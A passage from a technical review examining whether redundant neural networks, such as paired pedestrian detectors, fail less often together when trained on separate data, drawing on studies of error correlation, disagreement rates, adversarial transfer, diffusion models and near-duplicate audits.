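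The joint failure rate is the same with and without the split because both halves lack people on crutches exactly when the whole dataset does. But the split raises the probability that a given channel misses these people from 0.14 to 0.37. If a network needs two examples to learn instead of one, splitting also makes joint failures more likely, because an image in one half cannot make up for a shortage in the other. Both halves then contain too few examples with probability 0.54, compared with 0.41 for the full dataset.

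Splitting can help with errors that come from misleading examples. Suppose a labeller marked one wheelchair user as background, and any network trained on this image learns to ignore similar people. If both networks train on all the data, both learn the mistake, but after a split only one does. Splitting helps only with isolated mistakes, not with those a labeller makes habitually.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how well a learner with one dataset can produce k accurate models that seldom all fail on the same input. They prove a limit that applies whatever method the learner uses. When the models have to recognise a rare case that may be absent from the data, getting the probability that all k fail below γ can require a dataset larger by a factor proportional to log(1/γ). Lowering that probability from one in ten to one in a thousand would take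 roughly three times as much data. They write that, for hard inputs, running several models gives "false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams".

They also describe a case where splitting provably helps. It assumes that the labels contain no noise, that at least one of the available rules is perfect, and that the learner picks a rule that fits all its training examples. If two such learners train on random halves of 2n examples, their joint failure rate is at most of order d/n, where d measures how flexible the set of rules is. In the worst case, a single learner trained on all the examples has an error rate of order (d/n) × log(n/d), and running two copies of it does not reduce this. When n/d is 1,000, the logarithm is about 7, although constant factors could change the practical advantage. Cohen and colleagues suggest that when joint failure would be catastrophic,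 deliberately splitting the data may be better than maximising the accuracy of one model.

That result compares the split with two copies of one model, but an engineer can also train two networks on the same data with different random seeds. According to Gottschalk and colleagues, two copies of one network would both be wrong on 8.8 percent of the EMNIST images and 27.7 percent of the CIFAR-10 images. Training two networks on separate parts of the data lowered these rates to 6.5 and 26.3 percent. Training them on the same data with different seeds lowered the rates to 6.5 and 22.3 percent, so splitting the data did no better than changing the seed on EMNIST and did worse on CIFAR-10.

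The proof also assumes that a perfect rule is available. Without that assumption, Cohen and colleagues can show only that the joint failure rate of two learners trained on separate halves lies between p² (independent failures) and p (complete overlap). They note that the learners may well share errors caused by an unsuitable set of rules.

### Training networks to make different errors

Engineers can also leave the dataset unsplit and train the networks to fail on different inputs. Gottschalk and colleagues did this with two networks on EMNIST by adding a penalty during training. Whenever one network is wrong on an image, the penalty increases with the probability that the other network assigns to the same wrong answer. A weight, λ, sets how much the penalty counts relative to ordinary accuracy.

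A moderate penalty did better than splitting the data. At λ = 7.5 the correlation fell to about 0.5, and the pair's joint accuracy rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5 percent. The researchers first define joint accuracy as the share of images that at least one network gets right, but later describe it as the accuracy of the two networks' pooled answer. The first definition fits the numbers, since the joint failure rate calculated above was 6.5 percent. If that is what they measured, the penalty reduced joint failures to roughly 5.6 percent, whereas splitting left them unchanged.

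Stronger penalties made the networks much less accurate. At λ = 200, the correlation was below 0.3, but average accuracy had dropped from 91 percent to about 72 percent. The researchers also trained groups of five networks. The share of images that at least one of the five got right was 96 percent without a penalty, 97 percent with λ = 10 and 93 percent with λ = 100. It fell at λ = 100, despite the lower mean correlation, because some of the networks had become very inaccurate. The worst was right on only 39 percent of the images. A different penalty, which acted directly on the correlation, made the correlation negative but improved the group less.

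The penalty had little effect on confident errors in EMNIST. The correlation stayed at 0.96 or higher for the half of the images classified most confidently, although it fell from 0.44 to 0.07 in the least confident bin. On CIFAR-10, the penalty also reduced the correlation for images classified fairly confidently, for example from 0.94 to 0.63 in the third bin.

Cohen and colleagues analyse another method that trains every model on the full dataset. It requires a learner whose answer on a given input depends mainly on the random seed and hardly at all on which dataset it was trained on. Let q be the probability that this learner is wrong on the input, and r the probability that its answer changes when it is trained on a newly drawn dataset with the same seed. If it is trained k times on one dataset with fresh seeds, the probability that all k models are wrong is at most (2q + √r)^k for all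 but a fraction of at most √r of the possible datasets.

With q = 0.05 and r = 0.01, this bound is 0.04 for two models, which is hardly better than the 0.05 for one. For five models it is about 0.0003. However, the amount of data needed to make a learner this insensitive to its sample grows roughly with 1/r². Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it more practical, for a small number of models, to collect k times the usual amount of data and partition it. Each model then still gets a full-sized sample, which it would not if a dataset of the usual size were partitioned.

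### Other N-version experiments

N-version machine learning applies N-version programming to trained models, but experiments often vary something other than the training data. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues ran three sizes of the YOLOv5 object detector in a driving simulator and damaged some of them by randomly changing their weights. A single damaged model affected the collision rate in up to 90 percent of scenarios, but a majority vote among three models could tolerate one damaged model.

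Wen and colleagues mention distinct training data as a possible source of diversity but did not test it. They also damaged each model separately, so their experiment shows little about weaknesses that several undamaged models learn from the same images.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) kept the training data the same and varied the type of model. On CIFAR-10, the errors of two convolutional networks were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of other models, such as random forests and simpler neural networks. Gottschalk and colleagues found that architecture barely matters, but they changed it only by adding a layer, and a different type of model may make more of a difference. However, Li and colleagues trained on only 2,000 images and did not try to make their models accurate, so their result might not hold for models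 good enough to deploy. They also trained no models on separate parts of the data, so their results do not show whether changing the type of model reduces shared errors more than splitting the data does.

For pedestrian detectors, the missing experiment would compare pairs trained on separate halves of a driving dataset with pairs trained on all of it using different seeds. A suitable measure is "coverage", which Nagao and Machida used to compare detectors and camera positions. Coverage is one minus the average share of detections that every version gets wrong, and it sets an upper limit on the reliability that any voting rule can achieve. By this measure, a split would be worthwhile only if the pairs trained on halves had higher coverage.

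## Experiments on how alike networks trained on separate halves become

Few researchers have counted how often networks trained on separate parts of a dataset fail together, but several have trained such networks for other reasons, usually to understand how networks learn, and compared the results. Their measurements still show limits on how often two such networks can fail together, and they cover larger networks and more datasets than the direct counts do.

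### Two networks disagree about as often as each is wrong

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of classifiers on random, non-overlapping parts of a dataset. The two classifiers in each pair had the same design, number of training examples and training procedure. Their *disagreement rate*, the share of test inputs on which they gave different answers, was close to the error rate of either one. This means they agreed about as often as either was correct, which Nakkiran and Bansal call the agreement property.

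The networks' error rates alone did not determine this result. Two networks that are each wrong on 10 percent of images could disagree on none of them, if they made identical mistakes, or on 20 percent, if they were never wrong on the same image.

The property held approximately for very different methods, and even classifiers with high error rates disagreed about as often as they erred. Nakkiran and Bansal trained ResNet18, a common image-recognition network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They drew two separate training sets of up to 25,000 images each from the 50,000 available. They also tested kernel methods, which classify an image by its similarity to the training images, on CIFAR-10 and on small pictures of clothing. For 92 tasks from a public archive, they trained decision trees, using 40 percent of the examples for each tree and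 20 percent for testing.

Nakkiran and Bansal tested the simplest explanation for the match between error and disagreement, and their results did not fit it. The explanation is that every network classifies easy images correctly and guesses at random among the ten classes on hard ones. On a hard image, a network would then match the correct label one time in ten and another network's guess one time in ten, so error and disagreement would be equal. Nakkiran and Bansal trained 100 networks, each on 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images, and recorded what proportion of them classified each test image correctly. Under this explanation, each proportion would be either 100 percent or about 10 percent, but the measured proportions did not cluster at these two values.

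The property also doesn't hold for individual images. For a kernel method trained on 1,000 images, accuracy and agreement differed by only 0.8 percentage points over the whole test set, but by an average of 13 points on individual images. On some images the classifiers agreed more often than they were right, because they favoured the same wrong answer, and on others they agreed less often than they were right. These differences nearly cancel over the whole test set, and Nakkiran and Bansal left the reason as an open question.

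They state the property for interpolating classifiers, which fit every training example correctly, tested on inputs from the same distribution as the training data. They write that it degrades on other inputs. They could not specify exactly which classifiers and datasets have the property, so engineers would have to check for it in their own networks.

### From disagreement to joint failure

Let both networks have the error rate ε, and let J be their joint failure rate. Two networks disagree if exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a share 2(ε − J) of inputs. They also disagree if both are wrong but give different labels. Call the share of such inputs d. The disagreement rate D is therefore

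D = 2(ε − J) + d,

and, rearranged,

J = ε − D/2 + d/2.

If the agreement property holds, D = ε and the joint failure rate is ε/2 + d/2. Since d cannot be negative, the two networks fail together on at least ε/2 of all inputs. When one network fails, the other also fails at least half the time, so adding a second network at most halves the failure rate.

If each network has an error rate of 5 percent, both are wrong on at least 2.5 percent of inputs, compared with 0.25 percent if they failed independently, and their failure correlation is at least 0.47. For the pedestrian detectors that each miss one person in a thousand, this would mean at least 500 joint failures per million instead of one. However, most networks in these experiments had error rates of several percent or more, so applying the property to such accurate detectors is an extrapolation.

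A detector that answers just "person" or "no person" has only one way to be wrong on a given image, so d = 0 and the joint failure rate is exactly ε/2. With more labels, the joint failure rate can be much higher. In the model with easy and hard images, for example, disagreement also equals error, but each network is wrong on 90 percent of the hard images and both are wrong on 81 percent, so when one fails, the other also fails 90 percent of the time. The pairs that Gottschalk and colleagues trained on separate data were also above the 50 percent minimum, at 62 percent on EMNIST and 78 percent on CIFAR-10.

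For two possible answers, the property also restricts the difficulty function. The joint failure rate after a split is E[θ²], and the error rate is E[θ], so E[θ²] = E[θ]/2, which is the same as

E[θ(1 − 2θ)] = 0.

Inputs with θ between 0 and 0.5 add to this average, and inputs with θ above 0.5 subtract from it. So unless θ is 0 or 0.5 on every input, there must be some inputs that most networks get wrong. Adding voters does harm on those inputs, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

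### Separate data compared with a new random seed

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) compared splitting the data with changing only the random seed. They trained pairs of networks, using many variants of ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. In some pairs, each network had its own half of the training set. In others, both networks trained on the same images but with different starting weights or in a different order.

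Two networks trained on the same images disagreed only slightly less than two trained on separate images. The error rate was typically 0.9 to 1.0 times the disagreement rate with separate data and 1.0 to 1.3 times with shared data. By the formula above, the minimum joint failure rate is 44 to 50 percent of ε for separate data and 50 to 62 percent for shared data. The second channel could therefore reduce failures by a factor of at most 2 to 2.25 if the data is split, and at most 1.6 to 2 if the networks differ only in their random seed.

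These ranges may compare networks trained on different amounts of data, because each network in a split pair can have at most half of the dataset. A second set of results allows a fairer comparison because each network had 10,000 training images. The table gives averages over 100 networks on CIFAR-10, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| What differed between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Minimum joint failure rate | Minimum chance that network 2 is also wrong, once network 1 is wrong |
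| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 16.2% | 48% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 16.4% | 48% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 18.4% | 54% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 18.4% | 55% |

The error rates are almost the same in all four rows, as expected with equal amounts of data. If the networks failed independently, both would be wrong on about 11 percent of the images. Separate training images lower the minimum from about 18.4 to 16.2 percent, a reduction of 12 percent, and also changing the starting weights makes almost no difference. The true reduction could be smaller, because some of the extra disagreement may come from images that both networks still get wrong but label differently. On the other hand, CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so 100 networks with 10,000 each cannot all have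 had separate sets. Any overlap between the training sets of the networks compared would make the split look slightly less effective than it is.

Jiang and colleagues ran the same comparison on CIFAR-100, where the networks were wrong on 68 percent of the images. Any two networks with that error rate must both be wrong on at least 36 percent of the images, so the formula's minimum of 33 percent for separate data adds no information.

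The CIFAR-10 figures also suggest that a split reduces joint failures only if halving the training set raises each network's error rate by less than about 13 percent, assuming joint failures are roughly proportional to the minimums in the table. At the most favourable ends of the two wider ranges, the limit would be 38 percent. In the MNIST experiment described earlier, networks trained on half the images made between 5 and 80 percent more errors, depending on their design. A split might therefore slightly reduce joint failures for some designs but clearly would not for others.

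Nakkiran and Bansal had noticed something similar in a few of their own experiments, where combining networks with different starting weights had much the same effect as combining networks with different training sets. This cannot be true of methods without randomness, such as kernel regression, which produces the same classifier each time it is run on the same data. Changing the data is one of the few ways to get a different classifier from such methods.

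### Why disagreement matches error

Jiang and colleagues trace the agreement property to calibration. When a very large number of trained networks vote on every image, the vote is calibrated if the share of networks voting for a label matches how often that label is correct. For example, among all the images on which 10 percent of the networks vote "person", 10 percent show a person. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the vote is calibrated, the average disagreement rate between two networks equals their average error rate.

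The proof is short when there are only two answers. If 10 percent of the networks vote "person" on each of 1,000 images and the vote is calibrated, 100 of the images show a person and 900 do not. A single network misses 90 of the 100 people and raises a false alarm on 90 of the 900 other images, making 180 errors. Two networks disagree on each image with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so they also disagree on 180 images. For any proportion q, the error rate and the disagreement rate are both 2q(1 − q).

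On the same images, both networks miss the person in 100 × 0.9² = 81 cases and both raise a false alarm in 900 × 0.1² = 9. These 90 joint failures are half of each network's 180 errors, as the agreement property requires. But the networks share 81 of their 90 misses and only 9 of their 90 false alarms. On these images, a car that brakes when either network detects someone would still miss nine tenths of the people that one network misses. On images where most networks vote "person", the proportions are reversed. An overall figure of one half can therefore hide a much higher figure for the pedestrians that most networks overlook, whom a second channel is meant to protect.

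Real networks come close to this ideal. Jiang and colleagues define a calibration error that limits how far disagreement and error can differ. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this limit was 4 to 5 percentage points for separate data and about 10 points for shared data, while the actual gaps were about 1 and 3 points. Calibration is sufficient but not necessary for disagreement to equal error, since they also construct a case where the two are equal although the vote is miscalibrated.

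Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this explanation is circular if the aim is to estimate error without labels. Checking whether the vote is calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, and with those labels one could measure the error directly. They also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken photographs from another collection. Calibration worsened as the networks disagreed more, even on the CIFAR-10 test images, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which calibration alone does not explain.

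The formula for J holds despite their criticism, because it only sorts the test images into groups and is valid for any measured ε and D. But the criticism matters to an engineer who wants to estimate how often two channels fail from how often they disagree on the road, where nobody labels the images.

### Unfamiliar images

The agreement property can fail badly when the test images differ from the training images. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on photographs of seven kinds of object and tested them on other photographs and on artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The last column again comes from the formula for J.

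| Test images | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Minimum chance that network 2 is also wrong, once network 1 is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 2.5% | 3.2% | 34% |
| Artworks | 33% | 26% | 60% |
| Cartoons | 67% | 21% | 84% |
| Sketches | 72% | 25% | 83% |

On sketches, the two networks disagreed 25 percent of the time but had an error rate of 72 percent, so using their disagreement rate to estimate their error rate would have given a figure far too low. The same could happen with two pedestrian detectors in snow if neither had trained on it. A monitor that compares their answers would then find few disagreements while both missed people.

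These pairs trained on the same images, and most of their starting weights came from the same pretrained network, so the experiment does not test the effect of splitting the data. Pretraining is not the only cause of the shared errors, since networks that started from random weights were wrong on 78 percent of the sketches and disagreed on 24 percent. If each network had trained on a separate half of the photographs, neither would have seen a sketch during training.

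In the first row of the table, however, which covers familiar photographs, the networks were quite accurate and disagreed somewhat more often than they were wrong. This lowers the minimum from one half to about one third. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs and may be chance. But Jiang and colleagues also found a larger departure from the agreement property in simple networks trained on all of MNIST, and that departure disappeared when they cut the training set to 2,000 images. The factor of two may therefore not be a firm limit for very accurate networks.

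### Images altered to fool one network

Another way to compare two networks is to find inputs that one misclassifies and test the other on them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did this with *adversarial examples*, images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make a given network misclassify it.

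To test whether such images depend on the training set, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. Networks A and B trained on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same layer sizes, and B had larger layers. Each network misclassified about 2 percent of ordinary test images. The table gives their error rates on the altered images and, for comparison, on images with random noise of similar strength.

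| Images | Error of A (first half) | Error of B (first half, larger layers) | Error of C (second half) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered to fool A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Altered to fool B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Altered to fool C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered to fool A, stronger change | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Altered to fool B, stronger change | 96% | 100% | 22% |
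| Altered to fool C, stronger change | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise, stronger | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

With the smallest changes, few of the images made for one network also fooled a network trained on the other half, though the error rates were about two to four times as high as with random noise. Szegedy and colleagues then made each change stronger while keeping its pattern. The images made for A then fooled C 43 percent of the time, about 16 times the rate for random noise. The two networks had no training images in common, so they must have acquired the same weakness from what the halves share or from the way such networks learn.

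Splitting the data helped much more here than in the experiments with ordinary images. The stronger images made for A fooled B, which was trained on the same data, 98 percent of the time and C 43 percent of the time. Those made for B fooled A 96 percent of the time and C 22 percent. However, Szegedy and colleagues did not test a network that had the same data and design as A but a new seed, so their experiment does not show how much of the benefit reseeding alone would have provided.

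These percentages apply to images constructed to fool a network, so they don't measure how often both networks would fail together in normal use. They matter if an attacker might alter a road sign or a camera's input. The split would then probably help less than the table suggests, because Szegedy and colleagues aimed each change at one network, and an attacker who knew about both channels could search for a change that fools both. The networks were small even for 2013, and none of the three was convolutional, unlike most networks that process camera images.

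### Image generators trained on different faces

The strongest sign that networks trained on separate data can become alike comes from diffusion models. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting with pure noise and repeatedly applying a network trained to remove noise from images. Two models that start from the same noise will produce the same picture only if they have learned nearly the same way of removing it.

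Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of diffusion models on separate sets of celebrity photographs, reduced to 80 × 80 pixels. They first removed duplicates, so that copies of the same photograph in both sets could not explain a resemblance between the models. The sets ranged in size from one image to 100,000.

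With up to 100 images per set, each model memorised its training images and reproduced them almost exactly, so the two models generated different faces. With 1,000 images, the generated faces resembled particular training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly identical faces from the same noise, and these resembled no image in either training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also report results for pictures of bedrooms and for a second network design.

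The equivalent of the sampling term had almost vanished at 100,000 images, as the theory predicts for large datasets. Splitting the data made the models differ most when the sets were so small that the models had only memorised them, and such models are of little use on new images.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues stress that models trained on separate data can converge and still be systematically wrong. They demonstrate this with computer-generated images of discs, for which they knew the best possible way to remove noise. Even after training on 100,000 discs, their network left some noise that an ideal one would have removed, because its design favours certain patterns along edges and in smooth areas. A second network of the same design, trained on 100,000 other discs, would presumably leave the same kind of noise.

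Wang (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, gives a simpler explanation for the resemblance. Two random parts of a dataset have nearly the same average image and nearly the same correlations between pixels, and these statistics alone predict much of what the models generate. In Wang's theory, the remaining disagreement depends on the dataset size, the input and the direction in which the images vary. Wang derived the theory for linear models and checked its predictions on two kinds of neural network that had not memorised their data.

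According to the theory, limited data also makes a model suppress the less common kinds of variation, so its pictures move closer to the average of the dataset. This error remains when models trained on different samples are averaged, so two models trained on separate halves would tend to share it. Halving the data would therefore add to their shared errors, while using separate samples would reduce them. Generated faces have no correct answer, so neither experiment can show how the two effects would balance in a pair of pedestrian detectors.

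## Audits of near-duplicates that cross a split

Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed duplicates from their celebrity photographs before dividing them between two diffusion models. An engineer who skips this step may train both channels on the same picture, even if no file name appears on both lists. The two training sets are then not the independent samples the theory assumes. *Near-duplicates*, examples that are almost copies of each other, are common in many datasets, and each method of finding them misses some.

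### How copies end up in both parts

Many copies come from the web, where one photograph may appear on several sites in different sizes and crops. In *E-Waste-Bench*, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) collected pictures of data-centre hardware and found copies to which resellers had added their own watermarks. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) describes a set of scraped product photographs in which the same picture appeared at two sizes under the names of two different cheeses. Other near-duplicates come from photographing the same scene repeatedly. A photographer may take ten shots of one dog in a few seconds, and a car's camera running at 30 frames per second records 900 almost identical images during a 30-second stop at a red light.

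A random split scatters these copies. Suppose that a dataset contains a group of m near-copies and that an engineer assigns each image at random to one of k equal parts. All m copies land in a given part with probability (1/k)^m. This could happen in any of the k parts, so the group stays together with probability k × (1/k)^m = k^(1−m). Therefore

chance that the group lands in more than one part = 1 − k^(1−m).

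If each image is randomly assigned to one of two parts with equal probability, the chance that a group of near-duplicates ends up in both parts is 50 percent for a pair, 75 percent for three copies and 99.8 percent for ten video frames. With three parts, a pair is separated 67 percent of the time. These percentages are also the chance that a particular image in the group has a copy in another part.

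A few large groups of near-duplicates can matter more than many small ones. Lobandi and colleagues sorted 762,129 images into 389,169 such groups. About 70 percent of the groups contained only one image, but the largest contained 943. A random split would have left 75 percent of their test images with a near-duplicate in the training set.

### Counts in image datasets

Most audits look for test images that are copies of training images in the same dataset. A network can classify these images from memory, which inflates its test accuracy. These audits don't measure overlap between two parts of the training data.

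In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) audited CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 10,000 test images. They trained a small network on the training images and used it to turn every image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for images that look alike. For each test image, they found the training image with the closest embedding. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row contained clearly different images. They found duplicates in the training set for 286 of the CIFAR-10 test images (2.9 percent) and 891 of the CIFAR-100 test images (8.9 percent). The paper's headline figures of 3.3 and 10 percent also count test images that duplicate other test images.

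Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new pictures from the same parent collection and retested six network designs. The average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The duplicated images had been unusually easy. ResNet-110, for example, was wrong on 26.1 percent of the original CIFAR-100 test images but on only 2.9 percent of those with a duplicate in the training set.

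Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, searched CIFAR-10 for training images that nearly duplicate test images. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the training images. For each test image, they then fitted a datamodel, a linear formula that uses the list of images a network was trained on to predict how strongly it will favour the correct label. The training images with the largest weights usually look like the test image. Nine crowd workers compared each test image with its ten top-weighted training images. For about 10 percent of the test images, more than half of the workers chose the same training image as coming from the test image's scene.

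This is more than three times the share that Barz and Denzler found, probably in part because two quite different photographs can show the same scene. Barz and Denzler also mention another group's count of 8 percent. A figure for near-duplicates is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition and search method used.

Ilyas and colleagues also examined satellite images from Functional Map of the World, a dataset that includes each image's coordinates. Although the dataset had already been deduplicated, about 20 percent of the test images lay within 0.25 miles of a training image, and about 80 percent within 2.6 miles.

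The ImageNet training set contains exact copies of 797 of the 50,000 validation images. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that every copy has a different label in the training set than in the validation set, which suggests that ImageNet's makers removed copies within each class but not between classes. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, found near-identical training images for a further 1.78 percent of the validation images. All five datasets they checked had copies shared between training and evaluation images.

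Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, also searched for copies within the training set, so their count is the closest to the one needed for two channels trained on separate parts of it. They found that 5,836 of the 1.28 million training images, about 0.5 percent, had an exact copy in the training set. These images were in groups of two to four, and nearly all had a copy in a different class. If an engineer split the training set into random halves, 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the images in each half would have an exact copy in the other. Kisel and colleagues did not count near-duplicates within the training set, which are probably more numerous.

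Some specialised collections contain far more copies. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that 35.2 percent of the test images in RVL-CDIP, a set of scanned business documents, have a copy or near-copy in the training set. The share is 82 percent for specifications, because organisations reuse the same templates. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) reports 35.6 percent for a set of brain scans. For the product photographs in *Scoring, Not Learning*, 60.5 percent of the test images have a copy in the training set when the data is split by file name.

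Datasets with different names can also contain copies of the same images. Lobandi and colleagues compared nine public collections of electronic-waste photographs and found that 49 percent of the unique images had a near-duplicate in another collection, mostly because three of the nine were versions or re-uploads of one another. Ramos and colleagues found about 11 percent of the OpenImages test images in LAION, a collection of some 400 million web images. An engineer who downloads a second dataset to have a second source should therefore check it for copies of images from the first.

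### What carries over to two training parts

The RVL-CDIP audit suggests that copies would also cross between two training parts. It found a 35.4 percent overlap between the training and validation sets, nearly identical to the overlap for the test set. It concluded that the copies come from how the collection was assembled and do not depend on how it is later divided.

The CIFAR counts give a rough estimate of how many images in each half of a training set have a copy in the other half. If every duplicate is one of a pair, and the test images are a random sample, a copy is half as likely to be in one half of the training set as in the whole set. The estimate is then about 4.5 percent for CIFAR-100 and about 1.4 percent for CIFAR-10. Larger groups of copies would raise these figures towards the 8.9 and 2.9 percent that Barz and Denzler found for test images.

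The effect on joint failures depends on whether the copies have the right label. Ramos and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet validation images with identical or near-identical copies in the training set. It classified 96 percent of them correctly when the copy had the same label, but only 31 percent when the copy had a different one. Memorised labels explain only part of this gap, because many of the images are ambiguous, such as those of two similar dog breeds. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that a ResNet-50's accuracy on the affected images rose from 26.9 to 40.2 percent after retraining without the exact copies.

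Lobandi and colleagues found a similar pattern with labels that a model had assigned. They put near-duplicates of 37 percent of their test images back into the training set. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 percentage points when measured against human annotators' labels, but by 3.0 points when measured against the model's labels, because the network had memorised the label of each group of near-duplicates, whether it was right or wrong.

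Near-duplicates that cross a split between two networks weaken its protection against isolated labelling mistakes, such as a wheelchair user marked as background. If software copies that label to the next nine video frames, a random split almost certainly puts some of the ten frames in each half, so both networks can learn the mistake. Keeping all ten frames in the same half exposes only one network to it.

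Correctly labelled near-duplicates, by contrast, can help both networks when they cross the split. Ten good frames of a wheelchair user, scattered across both halves, can teach both networks to detect such people, whereas keeping the frames together leaves one network without any. Removing or grouping near-duplicates could therefore lower the correlation between the networks' failures while making each network less accurate.

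None of these audits measured how much the failure correlation between two networks falls after deduplication. They were meant to make test scores trustworthy, and copies within the training set hardly matter for that, so Barz and Denzler did not search for them. An experiment could fill this gap by dividing one dataset twice, once at random and once with every group of near-duplicates kept together, then training a network on each part and counting the joint failures of each pair.

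### A rough limit from the influence of single images

Measurements of how much single training images affect test results give some idea of what such an experiment would find. The *influence* of a training image on a test image is the probability that a network classifies the test image correctly if the training image is in its training set, minus that probability if it is not. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimated influences by training 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70 percent of the dataset.

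Only 8.88 percent of CIFAR-100 test images and 2.92 percent of ImageNet test images depended on a single training image with an influence of 0.15 or more. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, but more than 80 percent of the influences found were below 0.4. Removing all the influential training images from CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 percent, and nearly all of the loss came from the 8.88 percent of test images that those training images had influenced.

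Two parts that share copies are not independent, so the covariance between the two networks' failure probabilities adds to the joint failure rate. Suppose that a picture has copies in both parts, that it lowers the failure probability on x by its influence δ, and that a newly collected dataset would contain it with probability a. Either both networks learn from the picture or neither does, so it adds

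δ² × a(1 − a) ≤ δ²/4

to the covariance. An influence of 0.15 therefore adds at most 0.006 to the probability that both networks fail on x, and an influence of 0.4 adds at most 0.04.

The covariance of the two failure probabilities on one input cannot exceed 0.25, however many copies the parts share, because both probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If it reached 0.25 on every influenced test image, the joint failure rate would rise by 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.7 points on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 networks were wrong on about 24 percent of the test images, so their failure correlation would rise by about 0.12. The real increase is probably much smaller, since most of the influences were below 0.4.

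This limit covers only test images that depend heavily on a single training image, but many weak influences can add up. Ilyas and colleagues found that for about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images makes networks misclassify the test image, as does changing the labels of 35 well-chosen training images.

The method also misses large groups of near-duplicates. Suppose any one of ten video frames is enough to teach a network to detect a certain pedestrian. Removing one frame matters only if the other nine are also missing, which happens with probability 0.3⁹, about 1 in 50,000, when each network trains on a random 70 percent of the data. Each frame would then appear to have almost no influence, even though the network needs at least one of them. This limitation may be acceptable for collections of single photographs such as CIFAR-100, but it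 makes the method of little use for driving video.

### Streets that both parts contain

Driving datasets usually keep all the frames from one drive on the same side of a split, but a car may pass the same building the next day, and that drive may be on the other side. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured this overlap in two widely used datasets of 1,000 short drives each: nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2, recorded in six American cities. The share of test samples within 5 metres of a training sample is 85.5 percent in nuScenes and 41.9 percent in Argoverse 2.

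The researchers tested networks that draw a map of lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings from camera images. They trained and tested each network on the original split, on a new split with different places in the training and test sets, and on splits with different cities or districts in each. The scores below are MapTRv2's mean average precision, which measures how closely the network's lines match the true map on a scale from 0 to 100.

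| Dataset | Original split | Different places in the same cities | Different cities or districts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

Much of the score on the original nuScenes split came from networks memorizing streets during training. One network trained on that split correctly drew a side road that no camera could see, evidently because it had learned the map of that street.

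Two channels trained on different drives through the same streets could both memorise those streets. Both would then do well there and much worse elsewhere, so their failures would coincide on unfamiliar roads. Pedestrian detectors probably depend less on place than networks that map fixed features such as kerbs, because people move. The original splits were meant for detecting moving objects, and the researchers consider them fair for that task. Still, two detectors trained on the same streets could both learn to ignore a particular bus shelter and the people standing in it.

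*Do We Train on Test Data?* (2023) compared the accuracy of models that read licence plates on the usual split of CCPD, a large dataset, and on a split without duplicates. Accuracy was 1.17 to 5.2 percentage points lower without duplicates, depending on the model, or about 1,800 to 8,000 more misread plates.

### Finding copies and keeping them together

An engineer can search for copies in stages, starting with the method that takes the least computation. The first stage compares hashes, which are short codes that software computes from files. An ordinary hash such as MD5 finds files that are identical in every byte, but it misses a photograph that someone has resized or saved again. A perceptual hash changes only slightly after such edits, so software can look for images whose codes differ in only a few bits.

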